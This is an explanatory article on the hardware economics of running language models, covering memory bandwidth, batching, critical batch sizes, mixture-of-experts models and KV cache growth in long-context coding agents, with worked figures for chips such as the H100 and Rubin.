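# Memory bandwidth, batching and the choice between many slow AI copies and a few fast ones

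## What happens in the hardware when a language model writes a word?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, run on specialised chips in data centres. A company with a fixed set of these chips can run many copies of a model at once, each writing slowly on its own task, or fewer copies that write faster. How many copies fit and how fast each one writes depend on the size of the chips' memory, how fast the chips can read from it, and the delay in passing results from chip to chip.

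How this works affects whether AI systems could outmatch humans through numbers and speed. Claims about future AI workforces usually give both the number of copies and how fast each runs compared with a human. Both figures depend on the same chips, so an estimate that combines the most copies the hardware could run with the fastest speed it could reach describes a workforce that the hardware cannot run.

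### Weights, layers and the forward pass

Models handle text in tokens. A token is a common word, a piece of a rarer word or a punctuation mark, and every model has a fixed vocabulary of them. *KV Cache Sizing*, a technical guide from the storage vendor MinIO, lists 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary of Llama 3.1, a family of open models from Meta. It gives an average of about 0.75 English words per token.

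Training a model produces a very long list of numbers, called weights, which stay fixed while the model generates text. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) lists the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3, a small model, at 16 GB, since each weight takes 2 bytes at 16-bit precision. Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has a trillion weights, and *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Epoch AI, 2026) puts them at 500 GB even at half a byte each.

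The weights sit in high-bandwidth memory (HBM). *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) describes the usual layout, in which several stacks of memory sit beside one large processor. The H100, which NVIDIA introduced in 2022 and engineers still use as a yardstick, has 80 GB of HBM. The processor also has its own memory, called SRAM, which is much faster but much smaller. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) gives a figure of 50 MB of cache per chip. The 16 GB of weights do not fit in 50 MB, so the processor fetches a slice of them from HBM, calculates with it, and overwrites it with the next slice. It has to fetch all the weights again for the next token.

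A forward pass is one trip through all the layers of the model. It starts by turning the latest token into a list of a few thousand numbers (3,584 in Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba). The list then goes through a stack of layers with the same structure but different weights. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then transforms the result for the current token alone. Nearly all the work in both parts is multiplying the list by large tables of weights. The feed-forward part is usually larger. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (Chen, 2026) puts the weights in each of Qwen's 28 layers at about 470 MB, of which about 407 MB belong to the feed-forward network. The layers have to run in order because each takes the previous layer's output as its input.

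After the last layer, one more table of weights produces a score for every entry in the vocabulary. The software picks a token using those scores, adds it to the text and uses it as the input to the next forward pass.

Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with 8 billion weights needs about 16 billion operations per token. Attention adds a little arithmetic for short texts and much more for long ones. Many recent models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their weights for each token, so they need two operations per *active* weight. North Mini Code, a programming model described in Cohere's *Inside the megakernel serving engine for North Mini Code* (2026), uses 3.3 billion of its 30 billion weights per token. It does only as much arithmetic as a small model, but all 30 billion weights still have to be in memory because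 the next token may need different ones.

### Prefill, decoding and the KV cache

A request to a model has two phases, and they load the hardware very differently.

In the first phase, called prefill, the chip processes the user's input. All the input tokens are available from the start, so the chip can push them through each layer together and use every weight it reads for hundreds or thousands of tokens. Prefill ends with the first token of the answer. Decoding then produces the rest, one token per forward pass. It is sequential because the model needs the ninth token of the answer as input to compute the tenth. Extra chips can shorten each step, and some methods guess several tokens ahead and then check them, but the chips cannot simply run the steps of one answer side by side as in prefill. Ma and Patterson point out that reasoning models greatly lengthen decoding because they generate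 a long sequence of "thoughts" before the final answer.

Decoding would be far slower still without the KV cache. In every layer, attention computes three short lists of numbers for each token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the new token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far, turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, and averages the values in those proportions. In symbols, this is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, d is the length of a key, and softmax turns the scores into shares.

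In these models, a token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so they don't change as the text grows. The chip can compute them once and store them. Otherwise, it would have to run the entire text through the model again for every new token.

The cache takes up HBM, every copy needs its own, and the chip has to read it at each step. *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture*, a 2026 comparison of serving software, defines a decoding step as reading the weights and the request's cached state to compute one new token. With a short context, the cache adds little to the read. For Qwen-2.5-7B at 2,048 tokens, Chen counts about 4.2 MB of cache per layer, against the 470 MB of weights. But the cache grows with every token, and at long contexts it can become larger than the weights.

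### What the chip's two ratings measure

Two numbers from the chip's specification matter here. Peak FLOP/s is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOPs) the chip could do per second if it never had to wait for data. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second it can read from HBM.

NVIDIA rates the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers. That figure assumes sparsity, a scheme in which two of every four weights are zero and the chip skips them. For a model without such zeros, the peak is half that, about 989 trillion, or roughly 1,000 TFLOP/s. The chip's memory bandwidth is 3.35 TB/s, enough to read its entire 80 GB of memory in about 24 milliseconds.

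A chip's arithmetic rate gets most of the attention. That makes sense for training, which resembles prefill, but the rate can be very misleading for decoding. Austin, Douglas, Frostig and colleagues (2025) warn in *How to Scale Your Model* that a chip rated at 500 trillion operations per second may do a tenth of that if moving weights around in memory slows it down. The gap between arithmetic rate and memory bandwidth has also widened. Ma and Patterson report that between 2012 and 2022, the peak 64-bit arithmetic rate of NVIDIA's chips rose 80-fold, while bandwidth rose 17-fold.

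### Copies, serving groups and speed

A *copy* is one stream of text in progress, with its own context and its own KV cache. Many copies share a single set of weights in memory, so a copy is not a complete duplicate of the model. A *serving group* is the set of chips that together hold one full set of weights and serve those copies. One H100 is enough for the 8-billion-weight Llama. Kimi K2.6 has 500 GB of weights and would need at least seven H100s, and more to fit a substantial cache. In Epoch AI's calculation, it runs on racks of 72 newer NVIDIA chips, with 13.4 TB of HBM per rack. A company with more chips than one group needs can set up more groups, each with its own set of weights.

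*Serial speed* is the number of tokens per second that a single copy produces. *Throughput* is the number that all copies produce together, so if the copies run at the same speed,

copies × serial speed = throughput.

A hundred copies at 50 tokens per second have a throughput of 5,000 tokens per second, and so do ten copies at 500. A company usually can't swap one arrangement for the other on the same chips, though, and the faster one gives a lower total. For comparison, Epoch AI assumes that users expect at least 35 tokens, or about 26 English words, per second.

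The literature has no settled vocabulary for these concepts, and "instance" needs particular care. Erdil uses it for a group of chips, so "instance size" means the number of GPUs (graphics processing units, such as the H100) in the group. *Not All Prefills Are Equal*, a 2026 paper on serving conversations, similarly describes identical model instances that run on different GPUs and handle requests independently. Elsewhere, especially in forecasts of AI workforces, an instance is often one running copy. Since a single group can serve hundreds of copies, a reader who confuses the two senses can misjudge the size of a workforce by a factor of hundreds.

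### One copy on one chip

How fast can one copy run on one H100? Erdil gives a formula for the simplest case, with a short context and a model that fits on a single chip and uses all its weights for every token:

time per token = the larger of (p × N / B) and (2 × N × b / C)

Here N is the number of weights, p the bytes per weight, B the memory bandwidth, b the number of copies that advance together and C the peak FLOP/s. The first term is the time to read the weights, and the second is the time to do the arithmetic. The formula takes the larger of the two, not their sum, because the chip can fetch the next weights while it calculates with the current ones.

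For each token, the 8-billion-weight model at 2 bytes per weight requires the chip to read 16 GB, which takes about 4.8 milliseconds at 3.35 TB/s. The arithmetic for one copy is 16 billion operations per token, which takes 0.016 milliseconds at about 1,000 TFLOP/s. Reading takes about 300 times as long as the arithmetic and limits the copy to at most about 210 tokens per second. Dividing peak FLOP/s by the operations per token would give about 60,000 tokens per second, because that calculation ignores the reading time.

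With the same numbers, prefill for a 1,000-token prompt takes about 16 milliseconds, because it needs only one read of the weights and 1,000 tokens' worth of arithmetic. Writing a 1,000-token answer takes 4.8 seconds, because the weights must be read 1,000 times.

A chip with faster arithmetic does little to speed up a lone copy. *Human-Less LLM Serving*, a 2026 paper on throughput, does a similar calculation for a 7-billion-weight model on the A100, the H100's predecessor, and gets about 145 tokens per second. The A100 has a peak speed of 312 TFLOP/s and a bandwidth of about 2 TB/s. The H100 can do arithmetic more than three times as fast, but a lone copy can run only about 1.6 times as fast on it, in line with the increase in bandwidth.

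All these speeds are upper limits, and measured speeds fall well short of them. Chen timed Llama 3.1 8B, almost exactly the case above, on an H100 with a context of 2,048 tokens and standard PyTorch software. The ideal time was 30% of the measured time, so each token took about 16 milliseconds and the copy produced about 60 tokens per second. Much of the delay occurs because software splits a forward pass into many small programs, called kernels, and the flow of weights from memory stalls between them. When Chen recorded the whole sequence of kernel launches for Qwen-2.5-7B and replayed it as a unit, the time per token on the H100 fell from 14.8 to 11.8 milliseconds.

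Two groups have merged the entire forward pass into one program. Spector, Juravsky and colleagues (2025) did this for a Llama model with about 1.2 billion weights in *Look Ma, No Bubbles!*, and Cohere later did it for North Mini Code. Both groups compared their programs with vLLM, a widely used serving program.

| Model, one copy on one H100 | Ceiling, tokens per second | Share reached with common software | Share reached with one merged program | Source |
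|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | about 1,350 | at most 50% | 78% | Spector and colleagues |
| North Mini Code (3.3 billion active weights) | about 470 | 39% | 62% | Cohere |
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 205 | 30% | no figure | Chen |

The shares are not strictly comparable, since Chen used plain PyTorch and the other two comparisons used dedicated serving software. Better software can double the speed of a lone copy in some cases, but it still leaves the arithmetic units almost entirely idle. Even at the full 3.35 TB/s, one copy of the 8-billion-weight model would use about a third of one percent of the H100's peak FLOP/s. The way to use more is to share each read of the weights among several copies.

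## Why is it cheap to run many copies side by side?

Once a chip has fetched a slice of the weights from HBM, it can use that slice for any number of copies before overwriting it. Serving software therefore collects requests from many users and advances them all by one token in the same forward pass, or step. Engineers call this batching, and the number of copies that advance together is the batch size. The copies can work on unrelated tasks because they share only the weights. Each copy has its own KV cache, but with short contexts the caches take little time to read, so the calculations below leave them out at first.

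### One read of the weights, many tokens

In Erdil's formula for the time per token, only the arithmetic term, 2 × N × b / C, contains the batch size b. The time to read the weights, p × N / B, is the same for one copy as for a hundred. With 30 copies of the 8-billion-weight model on an H100, the arithmetic takes about half a millisecond. The chip can do it during the 4.8 milliseconds it spends reading the weights, so all 30 copies get their next token in the time one copy would need.

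This stops working when the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. Setting the two terms equal gives the critical batch size:

p × N / B = 2 × N × b* / C, so b* = p × C / (2 × B)

N cancels, so for a model that uses all its weights, b* depends on the chip and the number format but not on the model's size. For the H100 at 16 bits, b* is 2 × 989 / (2 × 3.35), or about 295.

Arithmetic intensity, the number of operations performed per byte read, gives the same number. A 16-bit weight takes up 2 bytes and each copy performs two operations with it, so the intensity equals the batch size. The H100 can do about 295 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. With a batch smaller than 295 or so, its arithmetic units are idle part of the time.

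Storing weights in fewer bits lowers b* only if it speeds up reading more than arithmetic. 8-bit weights take half as long to read as 16-bit weights, but the H100 also does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast, so b* stays at 295. If the chip stores weights in 4 bits and converts them back to 16 bits before multiplying, only the reading gets faster, and b* falls to about 74.

The table below applies the formula to the 8-billion-weight model on one H100, at Erdil's rental price of $2 per hour.

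| Batch size | Step time | Tokens per second, each copy | Tokens per second, all copies | Share of peak FLOP/s | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 ms | 209 | 209 | 0.3% | $2.65 |
| 30 | 4.8 ms | 209 | 6,280 | 10% | $0.09 |
| 300 | 4.9 ms | 206 | 61,800 | 100% | $0.009 |
| 3,000 | 48.5 ms | 21 | 61,800 | 100% | $0.009 |

Going from 1 copy to 300 cuts the cost per token almost 300-fold and barely slows the copies down. Going on to 3,000 doesn't reduce the cost any further, and every copy runs at a tenth of the speed. Erdil therefore recommends sending any requests beyond b* to another serving group. Ten chips with 300 copies each cost the same per token as one chip with 3,000, and their copies write ten times as fast. Only a company that has run out of chips has a reason to go above b*.

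The throughput in the last two rows is about 60,000 tokens per second, which is peak FLOP/s divided by the operations per token. The ideal chip reaches this only when it runs about 300 copies or more, and each copy then writes at most about 210 tokens per second.

### The critical batch size of current chips

The figures below come from NVIDIA's *A100 datasheet*, NVIDIA and AMD product pages, and, for Google's AI chips (TPUs), *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026). All arithmetic rates exclude sparsity. The figures in the GB200 and GB300 rows are the specifications of a 72-chip rack divided by 72.

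| Chip | Peak, trillion operations per second | Number format | Memory bandwidth | b* | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB) | 312 | 16 bits | 2.04 TB/s | 153 | NVIDIA |
| H100 | 989 | 16 bits | 3.35 TB/s | 295 | NVIDIA |
| GB200 | 10,000 | 4 bits | 8 TB/s | 312 | NVIDIA |
| GB300 | 15,000 | 4 bits | 8 TB/s | 469 | NVIDIA |
| Rubin | 35,000 | 4 bits | 19.2 TB/s | 456 | NVIDIA |
| MI455X | 40,300 | 4 bits | 23.3 TB/s | 432 | AMD |
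| TPU 8i | 10,100 | 4 bits | 8.6 TB/s | 294 | Gupta and Mugazambi |
| TPU 8t | 12,600 | 4 bits | 6.5 TB/s | 483 | Gupta and Mugazambi |

Rubin's 4-bit arithmetic rate is more than a hundred times the A100's 16-bit rate, but its b* at 4 bits is only three times as high, because bandwidth grew more than ninefold and a 4-bit weight takes a quarter as long to read as a 16-bit one. Much of the added arithmetic speed is available only in the smaller number formats, so Rubin's b* at 16 bits is only 208.

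Google built the 8t for training and the 8i for serving. The 8i has less arithmetic capacity than the 8t but about 1.3 times the bandwidth. Google said in a talk at the 2026 Hot Chips conference that this is because inference needs more HBM for each unit of compute, according to the hardware news site ServeTheHome.

These values of b* are only as reliable as the specifications used to calculate them. NVIDIA advertises 50,000 trillion operations per second for inference on Rubin, but a footnote marks this as a sparse figure. Using it would raise b* to about 650. The bandwidth specification has also changed. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* gave 22 TB/s at the launch, which would make b* about 398.

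### Mixture-of-experts models need larger batches

A mixture-of-experts model splits most of its feed-forward weights into blocks called experts and uses only a few of them for each token. Two copies in the same batch usually use different experts, so fewer of the weights read from memory serve both copies.

Erdil gives a formula for how much they share. Let s be the total number of experts divided by the number used per token. If each copy's experts are a random draw, the chance that a copy does not need a particular expert is 1 − 1/s, and the chance that none of b copies needs it is (1 − 1/s)^b. The chip therefore reads, on average, this share of the expert weights in each step:

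1 − (1 − 1/s)^b

It also reads the attention weights and the final vocabulary table, which every token uses.

Suppose a hypothetical model has 1 trillion weights, of which 32 billion are active for each token. If 10 billion weights serve every token and the other 990 billion are in experts, with 22 billion of those active, then s is 990/22, or 45.

| Batch size | Share of expert weights read | Weights read per step | Weights read per token produced |
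|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 32 billion | 32 billion |
| 10 | 20% | 209 billion | 21 billion |
| 30 | 49% | 496 billion | 17 billion |
| 100 | 89% | 895 billion | 9 billion |
| 300 | 99.9% | 999 billion | 3.3 billion |
| 10,000 | 100% | 1,000 billion | 0.1 billion |

Running the first few copies of a mixture-of-experts model together saves surprisingly little memory reading. Going from 1 copy to 10 cuts the reading per token by 90% in a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, but by only about a third in this example. With 10 copies, each step of the mixture-of-experts model takes more than six times as long because the chips have more experts to read, so the copies slow each other down at small batch sizes, even before arithmetic becomes a constraint.

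At large batch sizes, the chips read all the weights at every step but do arithmetic with only 32 billion of them per copy. This multiplies the critical batch size by the ratio of total to active weights, about 31, raising it to roughly 9,200 copies on H100s and 9,800 on GB200s. With only 300 copies, each expert would process fewer than seven tokens on average each time a chip read its weights. A rack of 72 GB200s running 9,800 copies would have about 136 per chip.

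In *Transformer Inference*, a set of notes on a textbook chapter, yashjayswal24 calls the design a training trick that makes inference harder. That is fair for a service with few users. At 30 copies, the hypothetical model reads about 15 times as many weights per step as a dense 32-billion-weight model. But a service with enough traffic to fill the batch can run a trillion-weight model with about as much arithmetic as a 32-billion-weight one, so the design favours large providers.

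The random-draw assumption is a simplification. Erdil points out that some models have shared experts that every token uses. If the copies tend to use the same experts, the chip reads fewer experts than the formula predicts.

Even large providers may use batches much smaller than b*. Erdil's full model also includes the time for communication between chips, which grows with the batch. In that model, the best batch sizes for customers who care a lot about speed range from 58 to 247 across five well-known AI models. The largest is for DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, running on 54 H100s.

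### How servers keep the batch full

Users send requests at different times and need answers of different lengths. Suppose a server starts four answers together, of 100, 200, 300 and 1,000 tokens, and accepts no new work until all four are done. It runs 1,000 steps with room for four copies in each, and leaves 60% of those 4,000 places unused.

Continuous batching avoids this by letting the server change the batch after every step. When an answer is finished, a waiting request takes its place at once. mlechner's *The Economics of LLM Inference* describes how serving programs such as vLLM and SGLang do this with a scheduler, which has to balance each user's delay against the whole system's throughput.

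New requests cause another problem because each one starts with prefill. A prompt of 300 or more tokens can fill the chip by itself, since its tokens are processed in parallel and reach the critical batch size. But a 1,000-token prompt occupies the H100 in the earlier example for about 16 milliseconds, and if the server runs it as a separate step, all the other copies stop writing during that time.

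With chunked prefill, the server cuts the prompt into pieces and adds one piece to each decoding step. Suppose 40 copies are writing and the server adds 250 prompt tokens to each step. The chip then processes 290 tokens per step, just under b*, so in the simple model each step still takes 4.8 milliseconds. The prompt is ready after four steps, or 19 milliseconds instead of 16, and the 40 copies keep writing throughout. AMD's *Inference performance analysis in TraceLens*, a guide to its profiling software, describes this kind of mixed step as typical.

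*Mind the Memory Gap* (Recasens, Agullo and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of chunked prefill on two small models at their largest batch sizes. Throughput rose by 8% for one and 12% for the other, and the time between tokens fell by 11% and 13%. The gains were modest partly because prefill took up only 3 to 5% of the running time to begin with. The prompts averaged 161 tokens, and services with much longer prompts have more to gain.

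A third method is to run prefill and decoding on separate machines. One group of chips processes the prompt and sends the resulting KV cache to another group, which generates the answer. Long prompts then can't interrupt decoding, and engineers can set up each group for its own bottleneck, which is arithmetic for prefill and memory bandwidth for decoding.

The transfer can be quick. For Qwen-2.5-7B with a 2,048-token prompt, the cache is about 118 MB. Erdil gives a speed of 450 GB/s for one direction of the link between H100s in the same machine, and at that speed the transfer takes roughly a quarter of a millisecond. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA · Blackwell* lists Dynamo and SGLang as software that works this way and describes the GB200 rack as a natural fit because its 72 chips are directly linked to each other.

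### What a copy costs

The cost of running a copy depends on how many others run beside it, because they all share the work of reading the model's weights. On an H100 at $2 per hour, running the 8-billion-weight model for an hour costs $2 for a single copy, about 7 cents for each of 30 copies and less than a cent for each of 300. Adding a copy to a half-full batch costs almost nothing because the chip has to read the weights anyway, but a copy that needs its own serving group costs as much as the whole group.

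Published figures suggest that real services pool their users on this scale. NVIDIA's H100 page quotes an April 2026 SemiAnalysis benchmark of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, with a cost of about $0.09 per million tokens at 66 tokens per second for each user. At $2 per hour, $0.09 pays for 162 seconds on one chip, so the chip must produce about 6,200 tokens per second, enough for about 94 copies at that speed. A lone copy at the same speed would cost about $8.40 per million tokens. The 94 is a rough estimate because the benchmark may use a different hourly price or count input tokens as well.

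Low costs also depend on having enough requests at all hours. mlechner reports that in February 2026 an H100 cost $6.88 per hour on demand from Amazon, but probably only a little over $1 on a three-year reservation. The customer pays for a reserved chip even when it is idle, so at those prices a reserved chip that is busy less than about a sixth of the time costs more per hour of use than one rented on demand.

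mlechner argues that AI labs have the advantage here because they can fill quiet hours with training and research. Platforms that host many models can hope that demand for one peaks while demand for another is low. A company that runs one model for its own staff has neither option. This is an argument about incentives and not a measurement, but it follows from the arithmetic above. Requests for different models can't share a batch, so pooling works best when many users want the same one.

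The simple model doesn't explain why AI companies charge more for faster answers. *Entries for July 14, 2026* (2026), a blog's notes on a lecture by the chip designer Reiner Pope, describes "fast modes" that give about 2.5 times the speed for 6 times the price. Pope attributes the higher price mainly to batch size. But in the table for the 8-billion-weight model, cutting the batch from 300 to 30 speeds up the copies by less than 2% and makes each token about ten times as expensive. A smaller batch makes the remaining copies much faster only through effects missing from that table, such as fewer experts and KV caches to read and less communication between chips.

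### Measurements at large batch sizes

Recasens and colleagues found that KV caches mattered a great deal in tests of large batches on real hardware. They used vLLM on a single H100 with 64 GB of memory to serve four models. Two were older Meta OPT models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights, and two were Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion. In the detailed profiling, each request had 161 input tokens and 338 output tokens, the averages in a dataset of chatbot conversations.

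With OPT-2.7B, throughput rose from 225 tokens per second for one copy to 7,607 for 256 copies, counting both input and output tokens. That is a 33.8-fold increase, compared with 256-fold under perfect sharing. The running time hardly changed up to about 32 copies, as the simple model predicts, then grew roughly in proportion to the number of copies.

Running out of arithmetic capacity, a common explanation for such a plateau, doesn't explain this one. The profiler measured the chip's maximum memory bandwidth at 1.63 TB/s. If its arithmetic peak is that of a standard H100, b* would be about 600, which is above the largest batch of 512 used for any of the four models.

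The team traced the plateau to attention. Copies share the weights but not their KV caches, so every extra copy adds as much reading as the one before it. The team measured only 0.5 to 1 operation per byte in attention, both with a single copy and with the largest batch. Erdil's theory gives a maximum of 1 for 16-bit models in which each query has its own keys and values, as in these four. At the largest batch sizes, attention read from memory at more than 90% of the maximum rate and still spent over half of its processor cycles waiting for data. For OPT-1.3B, attention's share of the step time rose from about 5% at small batch sizes to over 40% at large ones.

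Some of the slowdown came from the chip waiting between steps for the server's ordinary processor to prepare the next batch, rather than from memory. For OPT-1.3B at 512 copies, this waiting took up to 30% of the time.

The 33.8-fold figure is probably a poor guide to today's large models. OPT-2.7B has only about 5.4 GB of weights, so with 256 copies the caches took up most of the 64 GB. Many newer models have more weights to share and store less cache per token. But the reason for the plateau applies more generally, because each copy has its own cache and batching can't spread the time spent reading it across copies.

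A provider may also do better with a smaller batch than the memory allows. In the measurements of OPT-1.3B, limiting the batch to 96 copies cut the time between tokens from 74 to 14 milliseconds, making each copy about five times as fast. Total throughput was 17% lower than with the largest batch.

The smaller batch also left enough memory for a second set of the same weights on the same chip. Together, the two sets had 12% higher throughput than one set running the largest batch, with 19 milliseconds between tokens, because one could use the chip while the other waited for the CPU. Llama 2 13B left no room for a second set, and its throughput was still rising when 80 copies filled the chip's memory.

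## How much memory does a copy with a long context need?

The batch calculations mostly left out the KV cache. That is reasonable for a chat of a few hundred tokens. But an AI agent, a model that works in a loop with tools such as a command line, can easily have 100,000 tokens in its context, and its cache can then take tens of gigabytes.

### The size of a cache

Attention runs as several heads side by side. In every layer, each key-value head stores one key and one value per token, and each of these is a list of numbers whose length is the head dimension. The cache of one copy, in bytes, is therefore

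2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number × context length

The factor of 2 counts the key and the value. Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion weights, has 88 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128. At 2 bytes per number, each token adds 360,448 bytes, or about 360 KB. An English word takes up almost half a megabyte in the cache, compared with a few bytes as text. A context of 100,000 tokens, about as long as a novel, needs 36 GB.

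The size of the cache limits how many copies fit in a serving group, and reading the cache slows down every step. A copy that is writing has both effects, but a copy that is waiting for something takes up memory without using any bandwidth.

### Why batching doesn't spread the cost

Let W be the size of the weights, K the size of one copy's cache and b the number of copies. Each step reads W + b × K bytes and produces b tokens, so the reading per token is

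W / b + K

A larger batch shrinks only the first term, because the copies don't share their caches, except for the part that covers any opening several texts have in common.

Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, timed a request with a 10,000-token context, first alone and then in a batch with much longer ones. Alone, it took 8.0 milliseconds per token. Adding one request with a 128,000-token context raised that to 11.1 milliseconds, and adding a second raised it to 14.4, so each long context added about the same amount of time. The short request became 80% slower because all copies in a batch have to wait for the same step to finish.

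### Mistral Large 2 at 100,000 tokens

Erdil uses Mistral Large 2 to show how this affects costs. Its weights take up 244 GB at 16 bits. Each copy's cache takes up 36 GB, so with 7 or more copies, the server has to read more cache data than weights. Eight H100s have 640 GB of memory, which leaves 396 GB after the weights are loaded. That is enough for the caches of 11 copies, but leaves no room for the other data a server needs.

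The table below gives the ideal speeds on those eight chips, assuming each chip costs $2 per hour and communication between them adds no delay.

| Copies | Read per step | Step time | Tokens per second, each copy | Tokens per second, all copies | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 280 GB | 10.4 ms | 96 | 96 | $46 |
| 4 | 388 GB | 14.5 ms | 69 | 276 | $16 |
| 7 | 496 GB | 18.5 ms | 54 | 378 | $12 |
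| 11 | 640 GB | 23.9 ms | 42 | 461 | $10 |

Adding copies still helps, but much less than with short contexts. Going from 7 to 11 copies cuts the cost by 18% and slows each copy by 23%.

More memory wouldn't solve the problem either. Reading a 36 GB cache takes one H100 about 11 milliseconds, so reading it a million times takes about three hours and costs about $6. No batch size can bring the cost below that. Erdil calls it a lower bound in most situations, since a provider can get around it a little by mixing long and short contexts in one batch, which gives the arithmetic units some work to do while the chip reads the long caches. Chang and colleagues measured how much this hurts users with short contexts.

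With a context of 10,000 tokens, each cache is 3.6 GB and 110 copies fit. A step still takes 24 milliseconds because the memory is just as full, but it produces ten times as many tokens, at about $1 per million. When caches fill most of the memory, making the context ten times as long cuts the number of copies to a tenth and raises the cost per token tenfold.

### The arithmetic that attention can do per byte

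With 11 copies at 100,000 tokens each, the arithmetic for each step would take less than a millisecond at peak FLOP/s, but reading from memory takes 24 milliseconds, so the chips run at about 4% of their peak. Attention's arithmetic intensity has a low ceiling, whatever the batch size.

The ceiling follows from the arithmetic for one cached token. Let d be the head dimension and p the number of bytes per value. A head compares its query with the token's key, which takes d multiplications and d additions. It then multiplies the token's value by the token's share of the attention and adds the result to a running total, which takes another d multiplications and d additions. The head therefore performs 4d operations for the 2 × d × p bytes it reads. If each head has its own keys and values, the intensity is 2/p operations per byte. At 16 bits, p is 2, so the intensity is one operation per byte,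 which is the limit for the models that Recasens and colleagues tested.

Most recent models use grouped-query attention, in which g query heads share each key-value head. The chip reads a key and a value once and uses them g times, so

arithmetic intensity = 4 × d × g / (2 × d × p) = 2 × g / p

The number of layers, the context length and the number of copies all cancel. Mistral Large 2 has 96 query heads for its 8 key-value heads, so g is 12 and the intensity is at most 12 operations per byte. The H100 needs about 295 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy, so attention can use at most 4% of the chip's peak arithmetic rate.

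Erdil finds group sizes of 4 to 12 in the leading open models with traditional attention, which puts their ceilings between about 1.4% and 4% on an H100. With a group size of 1, the ceiling is about 0.3%. Erdil concludes that memory bandwidth always limits decoding with long contexts in these models, and that overcoming this limit requires group sizes of around 100, compressed caches or a different form of attention.

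Prefill avoids this problem because it handles many queries for each key it reads, so long contexts widen the gap in cost between input and output tokens. In Erdil's analysis, the ideal ratio between the two prices at very long contexts depends almost entirely on g.

### How fast a copy can run when memory is full

In the table for Mistral Large 2, the 11 copies that fill the memory run at 42 tokens per second. That number has nothing to do with Mistral. If a machine's memory is full and every step reads all of it, each step takes at least the memory capacity divided by the bandwidth. No copy can then run faster than

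bandwidth / capacity

tokens per second. The table below applies this to several of NVIDIA's machines.

| Machine | Memory | Bandwidth | Highest speed with full memory, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 80 GB | 2.04 TB/s | 26 |
| H100 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 42 |
| GB200 rack, 72 chips | 13.4 TB | 576 TB/s | 43 |
| GB300 rack, 72 chips | 20 TB | 576 TB/s | 29 |
| Rubin | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | 67 |

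By NVIDIA's specifications, a GB200 rack has about 170 times the memory and bandwidth of an H100. It can hold far more copies, but when its memory is full, each copy runs no faster than on a full H100. The GB300 rack has 50% more memory than the GB200 rack but the same bandwidth, so filling it makes each copy a third slower. Rubin increases bandwidth more than memory. At the 22 TB/s that Tom's Hardware reported at the launch, it could read its full memory at most 76 times a second.

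A provider can exceed these speeds by leaving memory empty, but the number of copies then falls quickly. At 100 tokens per second, eight H100s can read 268 GB per step. The weights of Mistral Large 2 take up 244 GB of that, leaving 24 GB, which is less than one 100,000-token cache.

Erdil also concludes from the same calculation that above about 41 tokens per second, an H100 with unlimited memory would do no better than a real one, because it couldn't read the extra memory in the time it has for each token. Memory capacity therefore matters mainly to providers willing to run slow copies.

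The limit has exceptions. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens for the large one to check together, so one read of the memory can yield more than one token. A mixture-of-experts model with a small batch reads only some of its weights at each step. The chips also don't read the caches of copies that are waiting, which matters a great deal for agents.

### How contexts grow

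Each time an agent runs a command, the command and its result stay in its context. *The Storage View Of KV Cache* (Chen, Waddington and colleagues, 2026) compared records of 15 kinds of workload and found that the median context grew roughly linearly with the number of turns. The paper gives the growth in bytes for a small model. Converted to tokens, it ranges from about 80 per turn for a simulated telecoms helpdesk to about 1,600 for an agent that searches the web.

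Some agents also start with a lot of text, such as instructions, tool descriptions and loaded documents. In AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps, the starting context works out to about 88,000 tokens.

The most detailed figures are for coding agents. For *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected about 4,300 sessions of Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, from 43 developers. In the median step, the model had about 119,000 tokens of earlier context in its cache, received 875 new ones and wrote 214. A model with ordinary attention has to read the whole cache once for each of those 214 tokens. In steps where the context grew, it grew by 1,700 to 1,800 tokens on average, which at 360 KB per token would add more than half a gigabyte per step.

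Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, found even longer contexts in 393 Claude Code sessions at their own company, SemiAnalysis. The medians per request were 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens. Both medians give a lot of weight to long sessions, because those contain most of the steps. The median *TraceLab* session had only about 15 steps that followed a tool call, while the average was 74.

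*Capture the lifecycle* (2026) reports 9,000 to 374,000 tokens per request in three agent workloads, two of them from a large cloud provider. With contexts of this length, GLM-4.7, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu, needs 3 to 134 GB of cache per request. This is about 360 KB per token, the same as for Mistral Large 2. The largest of these caches would not fit on a single H100, even without the weights.

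When an agent's context gets close to the model's limit, the agent's software has the model replace it with a summary, a step called compaction. Chang and colleagues counted 3,170 compactions in one day's records of 35,037 sessions with a deployed coding agent, and 99% of them shortened the context by more than 70%. Zhu and colleagues found at least one compaction in about 10% of sessions. A long-running agent's context therefore repeatedly grows until it is nearly full, then shrinks to a short summary.

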